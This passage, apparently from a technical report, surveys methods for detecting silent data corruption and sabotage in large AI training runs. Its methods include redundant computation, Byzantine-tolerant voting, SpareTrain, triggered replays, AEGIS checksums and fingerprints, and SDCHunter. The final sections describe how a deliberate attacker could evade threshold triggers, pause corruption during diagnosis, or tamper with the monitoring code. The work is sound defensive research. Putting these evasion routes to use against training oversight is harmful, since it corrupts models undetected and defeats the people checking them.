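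Their program, Hawkeye, uses these rules to repeat the multiplication on an ordinary processor. It matched the original bits in every test on three generations of NVIDIA chips, including with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The original training run can keep its normal kernels, so the method doesn't slow it down. The checker only has to know which chip did the work.

One multiplication of that size involves about 69 billion individual products, and the processor has to imitate in software how the chip handles each of them. Hawkeye also reproduces only matrix multiplication, so replaying a whole step would require matching the other operations and the sums across the network. It is better suited to spot checks of single operations, such as the one that Verde's referee repeats at the end of a dispute.

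Imitation also provides slightly less independence than a second design does. If a chip design has a consistent error that shows up in Badash and colleagues' tests, the imitation would reproduce it. A rare flaw or hidden modification that the tests did not trigger would still cause a mismatch.

### When both runs use the wrong data or code

Even a fully independent second run leaves premises 1 and 2 unchecked. If an attacker changes the data, code or settings before either run begins, r = 1 and the chance of detection is zero at any audit rate.

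A replay of step 50,000 starts from the weights that step 49,999 should have produced. If someone alters those weights between the two steps, a replay of either step can still match its original. The reference run writes 1,000 checkpoints, and an altered checkpoint could enter training whenever the run restarts. The defender therefore needs to confirm that the weights at the start of each step have the same fingerprint as those at the end of the previous step, including across restarts.

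In Verde, the client specifies the starting weights, the training data and settings such as the optimizer and batch size. The referee has its own access to the model's description, starting weights and data. Each provider also records fingerprints of the numbers entering and leaving every operation, which makes it harder to substitute different inputs during a dispute. A defender checking its own training run should likewise take the specification from a protected copy, because a checker that takes it from the system under suspicion may replay the attacker's version.

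The defender can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file of training text when reviewers approve it, and check the fingerprint when the training program loads the file. The record should also include the order of the data and the random seeds. A second person can review every change to the code and settings, and two separately administered systems can build the program from the reviewed source and compare the results.

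The fast16 malware altered programs as the computer read them, so the running program could be wrong while the file on disk remained correct. Checking files on disk is therefore not enough. Symantec recommends regularly listing the drivers loaded on each machine, investigating any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and blocking programs that the organisation has not approved. A second run on a clean system could also expose this kind of change, because only the first run would use the altered program.

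A matching fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint. If the attacker put harmful text into the dataset before the reviewers approved it, both the fingerprint check and the recomputation will pass. Finding that text requires examining the data or testing how the trained model behaves.

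## Running everything two or three times

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) runs two copies of the computation. If their results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies, so training can continue with the result that two copies agree on, and the result that differs suggests which machine is at fault.

With either method the defender checks every step, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by choosing when to attack. The attacker would have to corrupt several copies identically, so the number of copies the defender needs depends on how many the attacker might control.

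### How many copies a defender needs

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) studies a setup in which a trusted coordinator hands out training data to workers. An attacker controls up to f of the workers and can make them return anything, including identical wrong answers. In the reference run, a worker would be one of the 64 data-parallel groups, and its task would be that group's share of a training step.

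If an attacker controls up to f groups and only f groups compute a share, all of them could return the same wrong gradient. With f + 1 copies, at least one comes from a group the attacker doesn't control, so a wrong gradient can't be unanimous. That is enough to detect an error but not to correct it, because the wrong copies may outnumber the right one. Correcting it by majority vote takes 2f + 1 copies, of which at least f + 1 are right and at most f are wrong. With 2f copies, the vote could tie.

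DMR and TMR are the case f = 1. Gupta and Vaidya define a scheme's efficiency as the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number the workers compute. They note that no deterministic scheme can guarantee a correct result and have an efficiency above 1/(f + 1) in every step.

| Groups the attacker may control (f) | Copies to detect | Efficiency | Copies to correct by vote | Efficiency |
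|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 7 | 14% |
| 10 | 11 | 9% | 21 | 5% |

Accidental faults need far fewer copies than this. The reference run might use ten defective chips, but two copies would still expose nearly every error, because two faults hardly ever produce the same wrong bits. The extra copies guard against errors that someone has coordinated.

Pairing groups at random only partly substitutes for running more copies. Suppose the attacker controls three of the 64 groups, and at each step the defender pairs the groups at random and gives both members of a pair the same work. Two of the attacker's groups would be paired with probability 3/63, or 4.8%, which is about 4,800 steps over the whole run. In any of those steps, the two groups could return the same wrong result and pass the check. Running four copies prevents this because the attacker controls only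 three groups, but it takes twice as much compute as running two.

In Gupta and Vaidya's method, reactive redundancy, the coordinator requests all 2f + 1 copies only after a disagreement, where f is the maximum number of bad workers. Each share normally goes to f + 1 workers. If their answers differ, the coordinator gives the share to f more workers and takes a vote. The coordinator can then identify at least one bad worker and drop it from the run, so at most f steps need the extra copies.

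With f = 1, the 64 groups compute 64 shares twice each step, for a total of 128 computations. Suppose groups 17 and 18 return different gradients for the same share. A third group computes it and agrees with group 18, so the coordinator keeps that gradient and removes group 17. Group 17 was working on two shares, so resolving the fault takes at most two extra computations. Permanent TMR would have added 6.4 million computations over the run.

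With f = 3, the groups make four copies of each share, or 256 computations per step. If the copies of a share disagree, the groups make three more, and at least four of the seven are correct. Once the coordinator has removed one bad group, at most two remain, so three copies are enough. But if the three bad groups return correct gradients throughout, the defender needs four copies of each share until the end of the run.

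A coordinator that can compute a few gradients itself needs fewer copies. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024), the coordinator picks two workers whose totals for the same data differ. It asks both for the sum over half of the data, then over half of the part where they differ, and so on until it finds a single gradient they disagree on. With eight gradients, this takes three rounds. The coordinator then computes that gradient itself and drops any worker that got it wrong.

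This gives the right answer even when bad workers outnumber good ones. For f = 3, four copies are enough if the coordinator can compute up to three gradients per step, and five are enough if it can compute only one. Hofmeister and colleagues show that the defender again needs seven copies without any trusted computation.

For a defender worried about sabotage, a small trusted machine is therefore a better purchase than the extra copies needed for a vote. In the reference run, computing a whole share would take a trusted group of about 156 chips. The referee in Arun and colleagues' Verde takes much less, about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, because it narrows the dispute to one operation.

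All these counts depend on the defender's guess at f, and an attacker who alters the software that every group runs controls all 64.

### How SpareTrain hides the second copy

Park and colleagues designed SpareTrain to run DMR with little overhead on the chips already doing the training. It gets the duplicate computations in three ways.

The copies that add the least computation come from work that training often repeats anyway. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Many runs therefore store only some of them and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Engineers call this activation checkpointing, which is different from saving checkpoints of the whole model.

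In a segment of four operations, F1 to F4, the software saves the input to F1 and the output of F4 and discards the three results in between. During the backward pass, it runs F1, F2 and F3 again to recover them. SpareTrain also repeats F4 and compares the output with the saved one. An error in either pass would normally carry through to that output, so repeating F4 is the only extra operation needed to check all four.

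Using the recomputation as the second copy of the forward pass roughly halves the extra arithmetic. Suppose the forward pass takes one unit of arithmetic, its recomputation another, and the rest of the backward pass two. Repeating everything adds four units. With the recomputation as the second copy, only the two backward units and the last operation of each segment need repeating.

SpareTrain postpones as many of the remaining checks as it can until the chip is waiting for data from other chips. The chip must keep the inputs and outputs of a postponed operation in memory until then, so the planner bundles neighbouring operations and stores only the bundle's inputs and outputs. In one example from Park and colleagues, a chip has 6 units of free memory and will be waiting for 5 units of time. One bundle needs 8 units of memory and another takes 6 units of time, so neither fits. The planner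 picks a third that needs 5 units of memory and 4 units of time.

Operations that don't fit anywhere run twice in a row, as in plain duplication. For most models, the planner uses a short trial run to make all these decisions before training. In a mixture-of-experts model, the work changes with the text, so the software makes some of them during training.

If two results differ, the system repeats the whole step, according to a summary of the design by Park and colleagues. Each repeat takes 20 seconds in the reference run, which would probably have three accidental incidents. Those repeats would take about a minute in total, so a permanent third copy would save too little time to justify the extra computation. Both results come from the same chip, so a mismatch also identifies that chip. If sabotage is the cause, the defender should remove the machine before repeating the step, because the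 attacker could otherwise force one repeat after another.

### What duplication cost in the experiments

Park and colleagues tested SpareTrain on up to 32 H200s, data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. They trained Llama-3-70B, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large, and Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters. In some tests they capped each chip's memory at 80 or 94 gigabytes. The table gives the range of speeds over three batch sizes, and the average overheads, which are calculated from the throughput charts in their conference poster.

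| Model | Memory per chip | Tokens per second, unprotected | Overhead of plain duplication | Overhead of SpareTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 GB | 227–262 | 27% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94 GB | 346–376 | 35% | 14% |
| Llama-3-70B | 141 GB | 431–445 | 34% | 11% |
| Mistral-Large | 80 GB | 122–138 | 26% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large | 94 GB | 140–163 | 27% | 11% |
| Mistral-Large | 141 GB | 162–188 | 27% | 10% |
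| Llama-4-Scout | 94 GB | 228–318 | 19% | 10% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 141 GB | 318–353 | 19% | 8% |

SpareTrain's overhead was 3–14%, and Park and colleagues report that it trained 12–35% faster than plain duplication. That overhead would add between about 17 hours and nearly four days to the reference run.

Plain duplication doubled the arithmetic but reduced throughput by much less than half. With Mistral-Large at the smallest batch size and memory limit, the unprotected run processed about 122 tokens per second, plain duplication 92 and SpareTrain 113. Duplication therefore reduced throughput by a quarter, and SpareTrain recovered about two-thirds of that loss.

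The chips' waiting time explains this. In the Mistral-Large run, the chips spent about 31% of each step calculating and 51% on communication between machines. With c = 0.31 and none of the repeats hidden, the formula from the first section, 1 − 1/(1 + c), gives an overhead of 24%, close to the measured 26%. For Llama-4-Scout, where the chips spent 21% of the step calculating, the formula gives 17%, against a measured 19%.

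With Mistral-Large, most of SpareTrain's speedup over plain duplication came from two of its techniques. Reusing the recomputed activations made training 11–17% faster. Fitting bundles of checks into the waits between pipeline stages brought the speedup to 22–24%, and scheduling the remaining operations one by one raised it to 23–29%.

Earlier attempts to hide duplicate work were less successful. *ReCycle* (2024) describes a previous system that ran redundant computation in pipeline gaps so that training could survive crashes. The extra computation still reduced throughput significantly and used more memory.

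Idle capacity also exists inside a chip. *Optimizing Software-Directed Instruction Replication for GPU Error Detection* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2018) duplicated individual instructions on single graphics chips. This increased run time by 69% on average, and better software reduced the increase to 36%. The paper estimated that small hardware changes would reduce it to 30%. The method protected about 87% of executed instructions, so it was not full DMR.

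### A better-tuned run leaves less room

SpareTrain's lowest overhead came from one of its slowest set-ups. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the checks reduced Llama-3-70B's throughput by only 3%, but even without them, training ran little more than half as fast as it did with 141 gigabytes. The smaller memory had forced the software to spread the model over more pipeline stages, and the longer waits between stages left more time for checks. With 141 gigabytes, the overhead was 11%, but the protected run still processed 381–398 tokens per second, far more than the unprotected run with 80 gigabytes.

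Park and colleagues' runs can be compared with larger ones by utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into training the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates the number of operations per token as six times the number of parameters the model uses for that token. If Park and colleagues' charts show tokens per second per chip, the only plausible reading for models of this size, the slowest Mistral-Large run did about 90 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or about 9% of an H200's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Llama 3's training reached 43% utilization on thousands of chips.

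Low utilization can come from waiting or from slow calculation. *Piper* (2026) separates the two:

utilization = efficiency while calculating × share of the step spent calculating

If the Llama 3 chips ran at 70% of their peak while calculating, they calculated for 0.43/0.70, or 61%, of the step. Plain duplication would then have an overhead of 38%. Some large runs are less well tuned. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady utilization of 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. If those chips also ran at 70% of their peak while calculating, they would calculate for 30% of the step, much as in the Mistral-Large experiment, and plain duplication would have an overhead of 23%.

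The next table shows the lowest overhead that SpareTrain's approach could reach if checks used all the idle time. The last column shows the overhead if recomputed activations also supplied half of the repeats without extra computation.

| Share of the step spent calculating | Plain duplication | All waits filled | All waits filled and activations reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
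| 61% | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| 80% | 44% | 38% | 17% |

Real overheads will be higher than the table's. It allows for zero overhead in the Mistral-Large experiment, but SpareTrain added 6% there, because memory limits how many checks a chip can postpone and Park and colleagues found the pipeline gaps too irregular to use. The last column also doesn't apply to every run. Meta trained Llama 3 on its standard 8,192-token sequences without activation checkpointing, so there would have been no repeated forward pass to reuse. For a reference run tuned like that one, hiding the checks would leave an overhead of 18% to 38%, or 5 to 14 extra days.

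Growing from 32 chips to 10,000 could increase or reduce the waiting time available for checks. Communication usually takes longer across more machines, but operators of large runs also work hard to overlap it with calculation, which reduces the waiting.

Delays on single chips also slow large runs more, because all the groups wait for the slowest one before combining their gradients. If a postponed check overran on each chip in one step in 10,000, a run on 10,000 chips would have at least one overrun in 63% of its steps. Lei and colleagues give this risk as a reason to limit and schedule checks carefully.

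Lei and colleagues' work at ByteDance is the best evidence that part of the approach scales. On jobs of around 10,000 chips, their system compares fingerprints of recomputed activations with those of the originals. This and the system's other checks slowed training by only 0.86%. But the comparison covers only selected operations, and the researchers consider rerunning everything too expensive at that size.

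### Putting the second copy on other machines

A copy run on another machine is more independent than SpareTrain's copy, but it takes more chip time because it can't run while the first machine is idle. The second set of chips has to exchange its own data and wait for its own results.

The defender can duplicate a run on separate machines by accepting a longer run or by using more chips. If half of the reference run's 10,000 chips repeat the work of the other half, throughput falls by 50% and the run takes 46 days instead of 23. With another 10,000 chips, the run still takes about 23 days but uses 11.2 million chip-hours instead of 5.6 million. Using separate machines doubles the chip-hours however well the run is tuned, but duplication on the same chip adds proportionally more time in a better-tuned run. Plain duplication on the same chip takes 1.31 times the original time when chips spend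 31% of each step calculating, and 1.61 times when they spend 61%. The extra chip-hours needed for separate machines, compared with duplication on the same chip, are therefore lowest in a well-tuned run.

Groups could also check each other's work. Group 18, for example, could compute its own share and then group 17's. All groups hold the same weights, so this needs no extra copy of the model. With the pipeline settings from the first section, the idle time at the ends of the pipeline equals 23% of the original calculating time, and it doesn't grow when each group processes twice as much text. The step would take 2.23/1.23, or 1.81, times as long, so the overhead would be 45% of the new step time. Combining the gradients once instead of twice would save a little more.

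Supercomputer researchers tried running copies of a program on separate machines before training runs reached this size. In *Detection and Correction of Silent Data Corruption for Large-Scale High-Performance Computing*, Fiala, Mueller and Engelmann ran scientific programs two or three times in parallel and compared the messages between processes. To limit traffic, each receiver got one full message and a short fingerprint of the same message from another copy. The programs needed two or three times as many processors and took up to about 30% longer to run. A training run could compare fingerprints of gradients in the same way, and would need to do so only once per step.

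Those researchers were also interested in crashes, because a second copy can carry on when the first fails. Fiala and colleagues cite an estimate that a week-long job on 100,000 nodes would spend only 35% of its time on useful work, with the rest going to checkpoints, restarts and repeated work. Under such conditions, doubling the machines could save enough time to justify the extra hardware.

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revisits the idea for AI training. The researchers simulated a cluster of 600,000 chips with a failure every five minutes and hour-long restarts. Keeping r full copies of the work multiplied the computation by r, but training with checkpoints alone hardly advanced.

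The reference run is far from that point. Lee and colleagues put the interval between failures at about three hours for 16,000 chips, which corresponds to nearly five hours for 10,000. If each failure led to 17 minutes of repeated steps and a 10-minute restart, failures would take up about 9% of the time. A second copy could save at most that 9%, but it would use half of the chips.

SPARe itself needs only two to three times the normal computation, even when it assigns 20 copies of each share, because it computes a spare copy only when a crash has removed the groups that would have supplied the gradient. Before the first crash, it computes every share once. That works well for crashes, which everyone can see, but it leaves no second copy to compare with a wrong gradient, so a defender against sabotage can't count on those savings.

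### Corruption confined to one step

Full duplication has its clearest advantage when an attacker corrupts a single share of a single step. If the copies are independent, duplication will almost certainly catch the error, whereas repeating a random 1% of the shares would miss it about 99% of the time.

The defender can also catch the error before it reaches the weights. If two groups have computed g₁₇, the system can compare the fingerprints of the two copies before it combines the 64 gradients. The defender then doesn't have to return to a checkpoint, but each step has to wait for the slower copy.

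The operations after that comparison need their own checks. With common methods of combining gradients, one chip adds up a portion of the numbers and sends the total to every group. An error in that sum reaches all 64 copies of the model, so comparing the copies won't reveal it, and another chip has to repeat the sum. If every group performs the full optimizer update, it is already computed 64 times, and comparing fingerprints of the new weights will reveal a group that got it wrong. Many large runs instead save memory by dividing the optimizer's work among the groups. Each part is then computed only once, so the defender has to compute it again.

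## Recomputing only what looks suspicious

Full duplication repeats every step, although nearly all of them are correct. A triggered check repeats a step, or part of one, only when a measurement looks abnormal. Google used this method when training the Gemini 2.5 models. In its earlier large runs, finding a machine that was silently corrupting data could take many hours, and engineers then had to redo many possibly corrupt steps. The newer system immediately replays any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums from each chip to find where the results went wrong. Within a few minutes, it identifies chips that have started to make intermittent errors.

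About 0.25% of the steps triggered a replay, and 6% of those replays revealed real corruption, which amounts to about 0.015% of all steps. At the same rates, the reference run would replay 250 of its 100,000 steps and find 15 corrupted ones. The replays would take about 83 minutes, whereas duplicating every operation would probably add days.

The other 235 replays would be false alarms. They do little harm, because a replay takes seconds and its checksums can be compared exactly with the originals. A more serious limitation is that Google could count only corrupted steps whose metrics looked suspicious. The true share of corrupted steps is therefore at least 0.015%, and the figures don't show how many the trigger missed.

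### What the training metrics miss

Zheng and colleagues tested several possible triggers at ByteDance, using both chips with confirmed defects and faults that they injected by changing values during training.

| What the check watches | Defective chips found | Injected faults found | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (with gradient length) | 16% | 127 steps |
| Length of the gradient | 25% (with loss) | 17% | 109 steps |
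| Whether the optimizer's running averages exceed calculated bounds | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |
| Fingerprints of two replicas (SDCHunter) | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

Engineers most often watch the loss and the gradient length, but most of the faults did not show up in these metrics. When the loss did react, it took 127 steps on average, or about 42 minutes in the reference run. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart, so the latest one could already contain the error.

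SDCHunter's figures measure how well it finds a fault once it is running, but in production it starts only after something else raises an alarm. If that alarm were a jump in gradient length, the combined system could catch no more than 17% of the injected faults.

A trigger can do better by watching how far the weights actually move. Altenbernd and colleagues calculate the typical size of the update in each group of weights and take the largest, R. They flag a step when R changes abruptly:

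change in R > μ / (α × √(increase in gradient length))

Here μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, and α sets the sensitivity. At the chosen value of α = 0.05, the threshold is 20 times the average change when the gradient has grown by 1 unit, and 10 times when it has grown by 4 units. The software recomputes any step that crosses the threshold.

They tested this on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps. Recomputing the flagged steps brought the final loss back to that of the fault-free runs. The monitoring reduced throughput by roughly 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the researchers had chosen the faults with the strongest effects, and they designed the trigger to ignore changes that looked harmless.

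The trigger did less well against other faults. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their own version on two small language models. When each fault altered only ten numbers, it removed 37–40% of the lasting increase in loss. It also lengthened each step by 11–12%, much more than Altenbernd and colleagues had measured, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

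### Checking a multiplication by its sums

A checker can find smaller errors by looking at individual operations instead of the whole step. AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, flags suspicious operations during training with a test that takes little compute. It later confirms or dismisses each one with an exact comparison.

For matrix multiplication, the cheap test calculates the sum of each row of the result in two ways:

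(AB)1 = A(B1)

The bold-looking 1 on each side stands for a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The left side adds up those rows:

19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93

The right side first adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplies A by those two numbers:

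1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty chip returned 51 instead of 50, the left side would give 94 for the second row and the right side would still give 93. The mismatch would show that there is an error in that row.

The test needs far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion individual products, while multiplying A by a single column takes about 17 million. Computing the two sets of row sums takes about another 34 million additions.

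Rounding makes the test harder to use in training. Chips usually store the results of a multiplication in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 300 are 2 apart, so a result of 301 is rounded to 300 or 302. Over a row of thousands of entries, these errors can add up to a larger mismatch than a real fault causes.

The matrix circuits add up the products in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits only at the end. Lei and colleagues therefore calculate the row sums from the 32-bit values, before rounding. To compare this with a test on the 16-bit values, they injected faults as large as the typical mismatch between the 32-bit sums on healthy hardware. The 32-bit test caught 98% of them. The 16-bit test did as well only when the faults were about 10,000 times larger, and it never located a fault in production.

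A similar test covers much of attention. For each token, attention calculates weights and uses them to average information from other tokens. Because the weights add up to 1, two of the gradients in the backward pass must have the same column sums. Comparing those sums can reveal an error in any of several earlier operations, including some in the forward pass, without a separate test for each multiplication.

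Even 32-bit sums differ slightly, so AEGIS needs a threshold. It raises the threshold after an alarm, for example by doubling it, then gradually lowers it if no more alarms follow. This keeps ordinary changes in the size of the numbers from triggering too many replays.

Checksums of this kind have long been used in scientific computing and were designed to catch accidental errors. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) describes a version that compares only the total of all the entries, which is 134 in the example above. This version is meant to detect a single wrong entry, because two accidental errors in such a short calculation are very unlikely. Checksums work only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication, so systems that use them typically run the non-linear operations twice.

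### Comparing work that the chips already do twice

AEGIS's other test, like SpareTrain, uses the results recomputed during activation checkpointing as a second copy. Storing the first copy in full would use up the memory that checkpointing saves, so AEGIS keeps only a short fingerprint of it.

The fingerprint combines all the numbers with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If a single bit changes in any of the numbers, the same bit of the fingerprint changes. With deterministic training, the two fingerprints must match exactly, so this test needs no threshold and can catch errors of any size.

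As in SpareTrain, checking the last result in each recomputed chain of operations is normally enough. In one case, one bit of a 32-bit number changed in a chip's memory between the two passes. The memory's error-correcting code reported no error, but the fingerprints didn't match.

An ordinary sum would be a weaker fingerprint than XOR. When Zhou and colleagues replaced XOR with a sum in OpGuard, ByteDance's debugging system, it found the exact location of only 14 of 20 production bugs, and it missed or was late to detect some errors that affected one token or one bit. Xia and colleagues use XOR but add a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's position, which makes two errors less likely to cancel out.

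Training runs contain other repeated results that engineers can compare. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodic comparisons of the weights across all copies of the model. The comparisons found silent corruption from defective chips and bugs in the training software. As described in the first section, they miss errors that entered before the groups combined their gradients.

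### Postponing the confirmation

When a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS continues training and investigates later. For most multiplications, it saves the row of A with the largest mismatch and the corresponding row of the result, then queues a verification task. The weights in B usually stay in memory, so they don't need to be saved. While the chip waits for data from another pipeline stage, it recomputes the result row from the saved row of A and compares it bit for bit with the original. The chip handles any tasks left at the end of a step in a short period reserved for them.

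This uses the same idle time as SpareTrain but needs much less of it, since only suspicious operations need replaying. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) also describes checking for silent corruption in idle periods, during a run that used tens of thousands of chips and only deterministic operations.

If the rows differ, AEGIS reports the chip, and training can restart from the previous checkpoint. Delaying the checks saves time, but it lets a corrupted result continue through the step before anyone knows it is wrong. To keep every error out of the weights, a defender would have to finish the queued checks before each update.

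### What AEGIS found in production

AEGIS identified 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours, involving 13 faulty chips. Only three caused visible failures, such as an invalid loss value, so an operator who waited for them would have missed the other 15.

The fingerprints found 12 of the incidents, and the checksums and related warnings found six. The fingerprints cover more kinds of operation, and ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of the multiplications. Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by replaying whole training tasks and examining unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty chip, which had corrupted an operation AEGIS didn't cover. There may have been others, since these searches could also miss rare faults.

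AEGIS also compares the checksum mismatches across data-parallel groups and issues a warning when a mismatch is, for example, a million times larger than usual. It issued 21 such warnings. Eleven came from chips with faults that engineers could reproduce, and six came from a single chip that looked suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three came from different chips early in training, when unusual values are common, so they may have been false alarms.

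The researchers also ran AEGIS on eight machines that had previously shown silent corruption. AEGIS caught all eight, although no single method within it did, and the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two. The manufacturer's tests were at a disadvantage because these machines had already passed strict offline tests before joining the training cluster.

The production overhead of 0.86% would add nearly five hours to the reference run. In separate tests on 128 to 1,024 chips, AEGIS lengthened steps by an average of 1.6% with row checksums. Adding column checksums, which cover the multiplications that compute weight gradients, raised this to about 2.4%, or 13 hours on the reference run.

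Those tests checked every multiplication of the types they covered. Checking fewer reduces the overhead nearly linearly, and ByteDance adjusted the sampling rate to stay within its budget. The 18 incidents come from production use at 0.86% overhead, so checking at the full 2.4% would be more thorough than the production checks were.

Sampling worked partly because the faults recurred. Every chip behind the incidents that AEGIS found made errors again, seconds to days later, so sampled checks that missed the first error could still catch a later one. Incidents also fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty chips. An attacker might corrupt a chip's work only once, and removing that chip would not necessarily stop the attack.

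### From an alarm to the faulty chip

After a trigger raises an alarm in a run with thousands of chips, the operator needs to find out which chip to remove. SDCHunter has its two replicas replay fewer than 100 steps and compares fingerprints of the results passed between pipeline stages. When a group's fingerprints don't match, the operator can remove that group's machines and resume training on the rest, usually within an hour of starting the diagnosis.

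The slower part of the diagnosis continues while training runs. SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time recording fingerprints of all the intermediate results. The first result that differs between the two groups identifies the operation and the chip, and confirming the fault takes less than an hour more. Zheng and colleagues report that the system had handled 40 incidents in production.

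They divide the work this way because detailed fingerprints add a lot of running time. The table gives the measured increase and the reported coverage, which appears to mean the share of intermediate results that the fingerprints check directly. The last column applies the increase to 100 steps of the reference run.

| Where the system takes fingerprints | Extra running time | Coverage | Time to replay 100 steps |
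|---|---|---|---|
| When chips communicate | 4.3% | 5.65% | 35 minutes |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | 46 minutes |
| After every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | 4.4 hours |

The coarse check can reveal errors outside the 6% it covers, because an error inside a layer usually changes the output that the chip sends to the next stage, and the check fingerprints that output. SDCHunter found 91% of the injected faults with these coarse fingerprints. More detailed fingerprints mainly help to locate the first error.

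Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off with OpGuard. Its online mode, which checks a small number of results at communication boundaries, lengthened training by at most about 1% but still found 21 machines with silent corruption that had passed the usual health checks. Checking every operation made training 1.8 to 1.95 times as long.

Detailed recording can also make a fault appear less often. When Zheng and colleagues recorded the work of two defective chips in detail, both made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing of the operations.

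A saboteur could stop the corruption once the investigation begins, and SDCHunter's two new replicas would then agree. Fingerprints saved from the original run avoid this problem. Saving them at communication boundaries lengthens the run by a few percent at most, but saving one after every kernel would make it nearly eight times as long.

### Small faults and false alarms

A trigger can do well against large faults and still do poorly against small ones. Xia and colleagues measured this for TrainSDC, which combines exact recomputation with a threshold. It recomputes the queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the others in attention. Faults in the queries and keys had little effect on later measurements but caused some of the largest lasting changes in the loss, so the researchers decided that monitoring alone was not enough.

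For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC measures how much each of several selected layers increases or reduces the overall size of the numbers passing through it. It compares each chip's measurements with those from other chips and from recent steps. If a measurement stands out, or a recomputed query or key doesn't match, TrainSDC replays the step before updating the weights.

The researchers trained two models on six chips and injected faults of three sizes. The table gives the share of forward-pass faults that triggered a replay.

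| Numbers altered by each fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The exact recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys, whatever its size. All 797 missed faults were in parts of the calculation that TrainSDC only monitors.

TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, or 0.06%. At that rate the reference run would have about 61 false alarms, and replaying those steps would take 20 minutes, but one alarm is too few to establish the rate precisely. TrainSDC lengthened steps by 1.65% with the Llama model and 6.76% with the Qwen model. Neither test shows how well the thresholds would work across thousands of chips.

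Lowering the threshold increased detection in one model but only added false alarms in the other. In a separate test of the monitoring, with faults affecting ten numbers each, the most sensitive setting caught all 48 faults in the Llama model but also flagged 33 of 200 correct steps. The researchers' chosen setting caught 17 faults and flagged no correct steps. With the Qwen model, every setting caught seven of the 48 faults, and the most sensitive one also flagged 17 correct steps.

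In the backward pass, TrainSDC reduces the harm from faults instead of detecting them. It multiplies the gradients by a power of two during the calculation and divides them by the same number before the update. Larger numbers have different bit patterns in this format, so a random bit flip is less likely to make them enormous. Scaling gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the wrong value directly.

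### When the corruption is deliberate

The detection rates for TrainSDC and SDCHunter are averages over faults that the researchers injected or found in defective chips. An attacker chooses which corruption to attempt, so the average is a poor guide to the chance of catching an attack.

The trigger for recomputation is a fixed function of the numbers in the run, so an attacker who knows the function and can see those numbers can work out in advance whether a particular corruption would set it off. The defender should assume that the trigger provides no protection against corruption that keeps the monitored numbers within their normal range.

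Google's replay rate of 0.25% is therefore not comparable to a random audit rate of q = 0.25%. Both repeat the same number of steps, but a random audit gives every corrupted step a 0.25% chance of being replayed, however normal it looks, while almost all the replays set off by a trigger are of steps with unusual metrics.

Triggers still restrict an attacker to changes small enough to pass as normal variation, since large, sudden changes to the weights would probably cause a replay. Small changes can add up over many steps, as in the earlier example of comparing results within a tolerance. The restriction is also weaker if the threshold adjusts to recent measurements, because the attacker may have influenced them. A defender can cap the threshold at a fixed value and have people review any increase beyond it.

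The monitoring program needs protection too. AEGIS runs inside the training software on the same chips it checks, which is reasonable for catching hardware faults. But someone who can alter the training code could also alter the checks or suppress their reports. Sending the fingerprints to a separately administered system would make this harder, although the training machines would still calculate them.

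Gaps in coverage also matter more against an attacker, who could learn what the checks cover. AEGIS missed only one known fault because of operations it didn't cover, and Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from the network during the deployment. Those results support leaving rare sources of accidental error unchecked, but not leaving the same parts of the system unchecked when the threat is sabotage.

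Exact fingerprints are a partial exception to these limits. AEGIS compares the activations it recomputes whether or not they look suspicious, so even a tiny error will normally show up if it occurs in only one of the two passes. But both passes use the same chip and software, so errors they share will go unnoticed. The comparison also leaves out most of the backward pass. XOR fingerprints catch accidents well, but many different sets of numbers share the same fingerprint. A defender against sabotage needs a cryptographic fingerprint, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of numbers that matches it.

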